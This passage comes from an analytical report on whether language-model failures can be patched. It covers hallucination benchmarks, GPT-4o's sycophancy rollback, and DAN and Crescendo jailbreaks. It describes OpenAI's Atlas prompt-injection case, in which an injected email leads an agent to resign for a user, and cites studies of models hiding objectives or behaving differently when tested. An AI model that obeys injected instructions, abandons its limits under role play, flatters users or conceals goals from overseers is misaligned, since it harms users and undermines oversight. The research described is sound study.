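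In this example, the hallucination rate is 50%, but only 20 of the model's 80 answers, or a quarter, were false. The rate can go up when a model learns something. If the same model correctly answered ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though it made no more mistakes.

### Leading models from November 2025 to September 2026

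When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three of the tested models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

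The next table shows some leading models' results per 100 questions on the first version of the test. The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, so it may be off by about one because of rounding.

| Model and release date | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
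| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63 | 20 | 17 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

(Gemini 3 Pro's score of 16 comes from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of early 2026, a little above its first result.)

The best net score rose by 27 points between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. About 7 of those points came from more right answers and 20 from fewer wrong ones. So the models learned more facts, but most of the improvement came from guessing less.

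The two Gemini 3 versions are the most informative pair. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the newer version's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In the table, the newer version gave about one fewer right answer per hundred questions and 18 fewer wrong ones. When Gao and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed penalty, it lost about two right answers for every three errors avoided. Google may have changed many other things between the two versions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had been guessing on many questions where its guesses were rarely right, and that Google could stop much of this within about three months.

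GPT-5.5 came out two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and answered slightly more questions correctly, but it also gave 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Google's progress in reducing wrong answers evidently did not carry over to OpenAI's next model.

### The spread in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed the old public questions and those that had become too easy, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models have lower net scores on the new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change in questions, not to any decline in the models.

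The change affected some models more than others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version of the test. Less than a month later, its rate on the new version was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Comparing Argon's 4% with rates from 2025 would therefore overstate the progress.

These are the results on version 1.1, again per 100 questions:

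| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 | 44 to 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Some of these numbers can be calculated from others. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Opus 5.5 a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48. If its accuracy is a, then a − 0.5 × (100 − a) = 48, so a is about 65. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and reports that only Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Astra's accuracy must therefore lie between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so its other figures could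 fall anywhere in a wide range.

Fable 5.2 has one of the highest hallucination rates in the table and also the highest net score. It guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are only about 630 of those among the 3,000 questions. With a sample of that size, chance alone could shift the hallucination rate by about four percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's rate is indistinguishable from GPT-6.2 Astra's.

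A model that knows little can still get a very low rate by rarely answering. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. On the last leaderboard for the old version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B lowest, at 1%. A 1% rate means the model declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it failed to get right.

The early 2026 leaderboard gave a rate of 0% for a reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus, a model that had scored 48% at launch. The zero looks more like missing data than perfect judgement, because this is a large model that answers many questions.

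### What developers chose

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. Yet one guesses on 11% of the questions it can't answer correctly and the other on 50%, so general ability doesn't determine how often a model guesses. The low rates probably come from training that rewards models for declining to answer. If so, developers whose models guess often could lower their rates by giving this more priority.

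Whether they should depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the benchmark's penalty of one point, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 67 to 54. With a penalty of three points, which suits a confidence target of 75%, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be almost level at 43, 44 and 42, and Opus 5.5 would drop to about 13. With a penalty of nine points, which suits a target of 90%, Argon would lead with about 29 and Fable 5.2 would drop to −29. Someone looking for ideas to check later may reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, but someone looking up the dose of a medicine should want a model that behaves more like Argon, or better still a reference book. These scores assume that the models would answer just as they did in the benchmark. A model that adjusted to a stated penalty could do well at every level, and He and colleagues tried to achieve this with training.

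Part of the spread may come from the incentives that Kalai and colleagues described, which have begun to change. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination 5%. Developers that want a high ranking therefore have a reason to reduce bad guesses, which lower a model's score.

However, the formula can penalize a model for learning more if it already knows most of the answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned enough to answer three more questions per hundred correctly, all of which it had previously declined. It would have 82 right, 12 wrong and 6 declined. The gain in accuracy would add 0.3 points to the index, but the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 67%, which would subtract almost 0.5 points. The index would fall even though the model had become more useful and made no more mistakes. The net score avoids this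 flaw because every additional right answer raises it.

Argon declined about half the questions on this benchmark, and the published figures don't show how many of those it would have got right. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model reports its sources correctly, because its questions are short and answered from memory. Misreporting sources was the most common remaining mistake on research papers when Fan and colleagues gave models web search.

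### Mistakes in news, voting advice and court filings

Studies of chatbots in use involve questions closer to those people ask, though each study covers only a narrow range of them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

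The headline figure of 45% could include correct answers with bad citations, so it is not a rate of false answers. The broadcasters also chose the questions and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, so the study tested the assistants hardest on what broadcasters care about most. Unlike the models in AA-Omniscience, the assistants had web access, and many of their faults were in how they used the material they found. The answers date from mid-2025, several model generations ago.

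Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Claude's poor result is surprising because Anthropic's models score highly on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary product. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers about elections. A model's score on a memory test is a poor guide to how accurately a product will answer voters, because polling places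 and deadlines change between elections and the answer depends heavily on whether the product looks up the current rules. The study also covers only one subject in one country during one month, and its average over seven chatbots isn't weighted by how many voters use each.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or suggested that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation to a judgment that does not exist. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Because each entry is based on a judge's decision, the database is better evidence that the harm is real than any benchmark. But it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots invent cases. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with a chatbot and got right, and a false citation enters the database only if a lawyer or litigant fails to check it, an opponent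 or judge notices, and the court mentions it in writing.

The number of court filings that cite invented cases can rise even as models improve. If ten times as many people used chatbots for their filings and the share of those filings with an invented case fell by half, courts would see five times as many filings with invented cases. That rise would matter a great deal to judges, but researchers could not conclude from it that hallucination was getting worse.

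These figures can't be sensibly averaged. Some are shares of all answers, some are shares of the questions not answered correctly, and some have no denominator. The people who collected them were also looking for different faults. A user who wants to know how far to trust a chatbot needs a measurement of that product on the kind of question they plan to ask, preferably with the same settings.

### The first role-play episodes, 2022 and 2023

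Error rates measure how common a failure is at one moment. Finding out whether patches last requires following a failure through successive repairs, and the failure with the longest public history is the use of personas to get around safeguards.

Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing ways to get around its refusals. Many of these prompts asked for a fictional scene in which a character said what the assistant would not. Another popular method was to tell the model to become a different chatbot that had no rules, the best known being DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". When OpenAI adjusted the model, users on Reddit and elsewhere rewrote the prompts, and numbered versions of DAN circulated through early 2023.

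Microsoft launched a chat mode for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot's replies sometimes became hostile or emotional, and it called itself Sydney, an internal code name. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours and asked it to describe its hidden, darker self. It later said that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

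On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. This patch was quick, needed no retraining, and stopped most of the strange two-hour conversations by ending every conversation early. But it also cut off people using the chatbot for long, harmless tasks, and Microsoft began to relax the limit within days.

The limit is similar to the guardrail that Wolf and colleagues later suggested, since it leaves less room for text that shifts the model towards another character. It did not make the model less prone to such shifts. Three years later, Lu and colleagues still saw models from other developers drift out of character in emotional conversations.

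Similarly, the DAN prompts of 2022 are obsolete, but role play, the general method behind them, has kept working through several rounds of patches. Developers can train a model to refuse a prompt that thousands of people have copied, and Claude v1.3 resisted role play more generally. Yet role play still helped people get past Anthropic's filters in February 2025.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

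Sycophancy has a shorter public history, but OpenAI documented one episode unusually well. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed whatever they felt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

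In the reinforcement learning for this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also changed the use of memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

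OpenAI's tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those that could hold back a release, and it decided to go ahead because of the good results. The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

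The rollback worked as a repair of the update. Engineers knew exactly which weights to restore, and restoring them removed everything the update had added, whether or not the account of the reward signals was right. It was a patch in the same sense as Anthropic's return to an earlier server configuration a few months later.

But the older version was sycophantic too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that both people and the reward models trained on people's choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Rolling back an update does not change that preference. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o, months after the rollback, had given sycophantic replies to 14.5% of prompts designed to draw them out, compared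 with less than 6% for GPT-5.

That improvement came from training aimed at the problem, but other measurements were less favourable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 leading models and human advisers responded to people's accounts of what they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than the humans, including in cases that involved deception. In the paper's experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use such a model again.

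This last result is the main reason to doubt that sycophancy will be fixed like an ordinary bug, because the developer has to train against something that many customers like. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some of those who protested missed GPT-4o's warmth, which is hard to separate from its agreeableness.

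### The Atlas browser and its cycle of patches

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI patched Atlas against a new class of prompt injections it had discovered internally. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the procedure, which the company plans to repeat for as long as the product exists.

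The cycle begins with an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times if necessary, before producing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI does not show them the agent's reasoning.

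Earlier automated attackers mostly got a model to print a certain phrase or make one unwanted tool call. This one could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent opens the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

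When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the browser agent against it, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records of these attacks to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's input and other safeguards around the model. The December 2025 update included a newly trained agent for all Atlas users. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

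Repeatedly finding attacks and training the model on many variants of them is much better than waiting for a theft and then blocking the thief's exact words. Each round is an adaptive test, and the training should protect against more than the examples found. OpenAI still called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams and social engineering. It said that the agent may encounter hostile text in any email, shared document, calendar invitation or web page, and that it can do almost anything the user can do in a browser, so a successful attack can do a great deal of damage. It also said that adversaries will keep changing their methods, and that the nature of the problem makes it hard to guarantee protection every time, as parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

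OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites wherever the task allows, check each confirmation request carefully, and give narrow instructions instead of telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed" with their email. Like the restrictions that David C recommended, these precautions limit the harm from an injection that gets through.

The account has no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's method than about its results. A more informative record would show how many attempts the same attacker needed to find the next successful class of attack after each round of patches. If it needed 1,000 attempts in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, the patches would be covering more of the problem each time, even if some attacks always remained. If it needed about 1,000 every time,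 the patches would be stopping known attacks without making new ones harder to find. OpenAI's attacker improves as language models do, which the company regards as a strength of the method, but this would also make raw yearly counts of discoveries hard to interpret.

### Why a failure may return

A failure that returns after many patches may be one that nobody knows how to remove. Role-play attacks fit this explanation, because they kept working against several developers, including Anthropic while it was trying hard to stop them. But recurrence alone doesn't prove it, since SQL injection also keeps returning even though its cure is known. Similarly, someone who looked only at the weakest models in FAR.AI's tests might have blamed the limits of the science for failures caused by neglect.

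A developer may also let a failure return because it cares more about something else. GPT-4o's sycophancy got worse when OpenAI gave more weight to users' ratings. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's best model had a hallucination rate of 50% in October 2026 and 59% in November. The newer model may guess more readily, or it may know more and have fewer questions left to miss. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, and neither would show that hallucination had become harder to prevent.

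The case that a problem is open is fairly strong if even the best-performing developer keeps failing after a serious effort and no competitor has a remedy. By this test, much of the guessing in AA-Omniscience is not an open problem, since Google's models are among the leading systems and do far less of it. That does not settle whether the facts those models still get wrong, or the right answers they may be withholding, are open problems. Prompt injection looks more stubborn, because OpenAI expected it to persist despite using its own attacker, retraining repeatedly and having a strong commercial incentive to fix it. However, a company selling a browser also benefits if customers come to see such attacks as unavoidable, like scams.

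Public records are also biased in the opposite direction, because a patch that works usually leaves nothing further to report. ChatGPT's leak of conversation titles in March 2023 stopped generating reports once it was fixed, as did the many crude jailbreaks that no longer work on any model. Collections of incidents therefore contain a larger share of failed patches than a fair sample would, which may make language models seem harder to repair than they are.

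## Expert classifications and the research agendas that follow from them

Researchers have also sorted these failures by cause. Their labels, such as "fundamental", "intrinsic" and "foundational", mean different things despite sounding similar, and only some imply that a problem will last.

### Tractable and fundamental problems of human feedback

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 23 problems with this method (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn people's rankings of answers into rewards for training the first ChatGPT. The paper classifies 13 of the problems as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

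Careless rating is one of the tractable problems. Raters get tired or hurry, partly because employers often pay them per example. A company can reduce mistakes without changing the method by improving raters' working conditions and checking their work.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection also count as tractable. Casper and colleagues think that robust optimisation, which trains a model to withstand the worst inputs as well as typical ones, can address them. But they concede that nobody has certified a model against realistic attacks.

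One of the fundamental problems is that people cannot judge difficult work well. In one cited study, people who checked a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Better pay would not remove this limit. As models take on work beyond human ability, developers would have to stop relying on human judgement the way RLHF does.

Another fundamental problem is that a model can mislead its raters. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is true. Suppose raters can verify 70 of every 100 answers and favour confident ones among the other 30. Better instructions might let them verify 80, but training would still reward confident answers among the other 20, whether or not they were correct.

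Casper and colleagues call their distinction "soft" and describe five of the 23 problems as marginal, including careless mistakes and jailbreaks. (In two places the paper says that the fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". This is evidently a slip for "could not", since its discussion says that RLHF cannot fully solve them.)

The paper's labels do not match the division between patchable faults and open problems. "Fundamental" describes a limit of one training method, and another method may already solve the problem. For example, human raters may be unable to judge a long mathematical proof, but a proof checker can, which solves the problem for formal mathematics. A "tractable" problem may also have no known solution, as with jailbreaks, which still work more than three years after the paper appeared.

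The same failure can also be both tractable and fundamental by the paper's definitions. If a model abandons its limits when given an unfamiliar role-play prompt, that is adversarial exploitation, which the paper calls tractable. It is also bad behavior on inputs unlike the training data, which the paper calls fundamental. Sycophancy can fit both labels too. If a model has learned to cater to the biases of particular raters, a company can choose better raters, but training will still reward the model for pleasing whoever rates it.

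### Intrinsic but manageable

Russinovich, Salem and two Microsoft colleagues are more pessimistic about the causes of safety problems but more optimistic about the consequences. *The Price of Intelligence*, their 2024 article for the engineering magazine *ACM Queue*, describes hallucination, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks as intrinsic to language models. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile instruction arrives in material such as an email, not from the user.

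They trace hallucination partly to chance. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computed, so it might recall a fact 99 times out of 100 and get it wrong once. It might also recall the fact for 99 wordings of a question and fail on the hundredth. They attribute prompt injection to the lack of a strict separation between instructions and data, as David C later did.

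In the Crescendo jailbreak, a user starts with an innocent request and escalates in small steps, each building on what the model has already agreed to. Salespeople and confidence tricksters use the same technique on people. Because pretraining teaches a model to continue text as a person would, Russinovich and colleagues regard the attack's success as correct behaviour for such a system, although it conflicts with the ethical rules that developers add later.

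The argument from chance is the weakest of these. A developer can make a model always choose its most probable token, and it will then give the same wrong birthday every time. Randomness also doesn't force a model to guess, since the model could put nearly all its probability on "I don't know". The argument about imitation is stronger, but many people refuse a gradual series of requests once they see where it is leading, so a model that imitates people won't necessarily give in.

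The article includes a hallucinated reference, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied for a claim about prompt injection. The cited paper does not exist, and the link leads to a paper on astrophysics. The article keeps the reference and labels it as false.

They consider all three problems "significant but surmountable" because organisations already build dependable processes out of fallible people. A bank, for example, may require two employees to approve a large payment. If each misses 5% of fraudulent payments and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. But if they learned from the same manual and have the same blind spot, both could miss close to 5%. Casper and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection, but warn that layers that fail independently may be hard to find.

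Russinovich and colleagues think the problems are certainly inherent in the models of 2024, and that hallucination and jailbreaks especially are probably inherent in language models of any kind. This leaves more room for a future design to solve prompt injection than to solve the other two.

### Eighteen foundational challenges

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) published a much longer agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. They call a challenge foundational if it would be very difficult to assure the safety of language models without overcoming it. The label describes how much depends on a problem, not whether it can be solved. They intend each question to be about the size of a graduate thesis, which suggests that they expect steady progress.

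Jailbreaks and prompt injections are together one of the 18 challenges. Part of the problem is that a model's input lacks robust privilege levels, so nothing guarantees that a developer's instructions take priority over a user's or a stranger's. Personas are closest to a different challenge, understanding in-context learning, which includes the question of which behaviours a prompt can produce at all.

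Anwar and colleagues don't give hallucination its own heading. The closest challenge they list is that systems built on language models can be untrustworthy, which covers uneven performance across subjects and people's overreliance on the answers. They class this as a sociotechnical challenge, where the solution depends on people and institutions as well as on the model. A false answer does more damage to someone who trusts it blindly, so a product that shows its sources clearly might reduce the harm even if the model made just as many mistakes.

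| Classification | False answers | Circumvention by users |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Confident errors that fool raters are fundamental to RLHF | Tractable, but marginal |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Intrinsic and manageable | Intrinsic and manageable |
| Anwar and colleagues | No separate challenge; closest to untrustworthy systems | Part of one foundational challenge |

None of these classifications measures how hard a problem is to solve. They are arguments by well-informed people, and the disagreement over jailbreaks shows how much a problem's classification depends on whether the question is about RLHF, language models or whole products.

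### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Around 60% disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness "would soon be solved".

The report paraphrases the question and does not define "soon" or give the number of people who answered it. Respondents could choose their topics, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered those on factuality, the pessimistic majority was about 160 people. The chapter's introduction generalizes this to "most scientists are pessimistic", which a survey of one association's volunteers cannot support.

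The answers are also old, since AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. As evidence that factuality was "far from solved", the panel noted that the best models answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-5 with web search later got nearly all of them right. But a high score on short questions doesn't establish that a system is factual by AAAI's definition, which requires it to refrain from outputting false statements. Research on new network architectures had the most support, with 73% of respondents rating it important or very important, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70%. Some respondents suggested that the field should aim to reduce risk instead of trying to "solve" factuality.

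AAAI held a follow-up discussion in 2026, which Smith (2026) introduced in *AAAI presidential panel* by calling the prevention of false outputs "AI's toughest problem". She was describing the subject of a conversation among three panellists and a moderator, so we can't infer from her phrase whether the wider community has changed its mind.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked where money would do the most good. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien who led *Deep Ignorance*.) Respondents scored their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The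 second was that about $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores.

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 to 8 |
| Debate between models | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
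| Uncertainty quantification | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 to 7 |

Only four people rated jailbreaks, too few to conclude that experts consider them a minor problem. If one of the four had scored the area's tractability one point higher, the average would have been 3.5 and the area would have moved up to 44th place. People were also invited to the survey largely because they had published in the listed areas, and some may have favoured their own work.

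Hallucination again has no entry. The list of areas drew heavily on the agenda by Anwar and colleagues, so the omission carries over from there and is not independent evidence that the subject is unimportant. The definition of severe harm would also have lowered the ranking of everyday falsehoods. For example, a chatbot that gives a million people slightly wrong tax advice may cause a lot of trouble without causing any deaths or $10 billion in losses.

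### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest expert assessment, does not rank problems. It describes fabricated information as one of several reliability failures, alongside flawed code and misleading advice. It finds that current techniques reduce the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that hallucinations have become less common.

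The report likewise finds that safeguards are improving but can still be circumvented. It treats both failures as matters of degree, which fits the records of released systems better than dividing problems into solved and unsolvable. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves readers to decide what failure rate they can accept.

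The press release also mentions a newer problem, which is that some models can tell whether they are being evaluated or used for real, and may behave differently as a result. A developer could then measure a low rate of bad behaviour that does not hold outside the test. Computer Weekly quotes a related passage about the lack of evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. A safeguard that works at a leading laboratory may work less well at a company with no security team.

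### Honesty and calibration

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true instead of imitating the people who make them. An ordinary language model learns from the sentence "the bridge is safe" that people write such sentences. Scientist AI is supposed to record that somebody wrote it and treat the bridge's safety as an unknown to be inferred from all the evidence. LawZero is investigating whether a large neural network can learn to distinguish what people write from what is true.

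Calibration would be necessary for success but not sufficient. If half of a set of statements are true, a system that gives every statement a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better system would give most statements probabilities near 0 or 100%, be right about as often as it predicted, and do both on subjects where its training data were full of confident mistakes.

Experts are divided on such designs. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues covered verifiable architectures, including ones that use a similar kind of probabilistic system to guarantee safety. The 12 experts who rated this area disagreed more about its importance and tractability, taken together, than raters did about any other area the survey reported on.

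OpenAI is studying the narrower question of whether a model will report misbehaviour that its developer cannot see. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers had a model answer a request and then write a separate report, or confession, on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalised for admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in only 4.4% of cases on average.

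This could expose a model that knowingly cuts corners, but it does much less for hallucination, because a model that treats a wrong date as correct has no known error to confess.

### Robustness to hostile input

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas, on which it planned to spend $40 million. One area covered jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, and another covered alternatives to adversarial training, the usual practice of finding attacks and training the model to resist them.

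Adversarial training can cover only attacks that people or programs have already found. Researchers looking for alternatives therefore want to know whether a developer can make a model resist attacks that nobody has found yet. They could test this by training a model without any examples of one class of attack, such as role play, and then having skilled attackers try that class against it. If breaking the model took about 20 hours both with role play and with the methods covered in training, the protection would have carried over. If role play took only ten minutes, the model would have learned to resist only the kinds of attack it was trained on.

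Such comparisons need common rules about what attackers may know and what counts as success. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents an agenda written with the research organisation RAND, finds that the field lacks shared tools of this kind. It rates common resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices as the most cost-effective priorities. These would make it easier to tell which defences stop jailbreaks, though they would not stop any themselves.

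The agenda describes more ambitious work, such as making confidential computing widely available, as more important but also harder. Confidential computing guards against theft by protecting data and model weights while a chip is processing them, but it would not stop a user from persuading a model to ignore its limits.

### Personas and character training

Marks and colleagues, who regard the trained assistant as one of a model's many characters, recommend adding stories of well-behaved AI systems to the training data. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit, tested a form of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. When they added more documents about AI behaving well, the rate of misaligned answers on their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened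 the effect but did not remove it.

This raises a concrete question for the science of personas, which is whether a character that a model absorbs early in training is more robust than one the developer adds at the end. The study shows that pretraining text can change a model's default behavior, but not that this protects against persona-based circumvention. To test that, researchers would need to compare two models that behave equally well in ordinary use, one shaped during pretraining and one only afterwards, and measure how much more effort it takes to make the first abandon its character.

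*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at a later stage. The researchers trained 11 characters into three small open models, then pressed the models to drop them. The trained characters held up better than ones created with a system prompt or activation steering, with little effect on the models' general abilities. But most people who try to jailbreak a commercial model want forbidden help, and a model could provide it while keeping its cheerful tone.

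Developers also have to decide what a firm character should refuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) begins its chapter on building trustworthy systems with specification, the task of defining a system's purpose. If a novelist wants a convincing poisoner who threatens and lies in dialogue, the model should play the part without giving a working recipe for poison. A model that never left its usual persona would be useless for fiction. The model therefore has to keep certain limits in every role, and someone has to specify those limits before anybody can test for them.

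### Interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he wants interpretability methods by 2027 that "can reliably detect most model problems". He compares them to a brain scan that a developer could run before releasing a model.

Anthropic had already tried a small version of such a test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), one group trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

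A run of such tests could show whether Anthropic has reached its goal. Investigators would have to find most of the planted faults and clear the models that have none. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a serious hidden problem, and a scan detects 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that emerged during months of ordinary training.

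Researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues seem more confident in this kind of validation than in mapping a network's parts. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, with little disagreement among raters, while analyzing individual features and circuits ranked 60th, with some of the widest disagreement in the survey. Applied tests may have rated higher because respondents were judging what could reduce severe harm within two years, and detailed maps may take longer to become useful.

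### Answers that people cannot check

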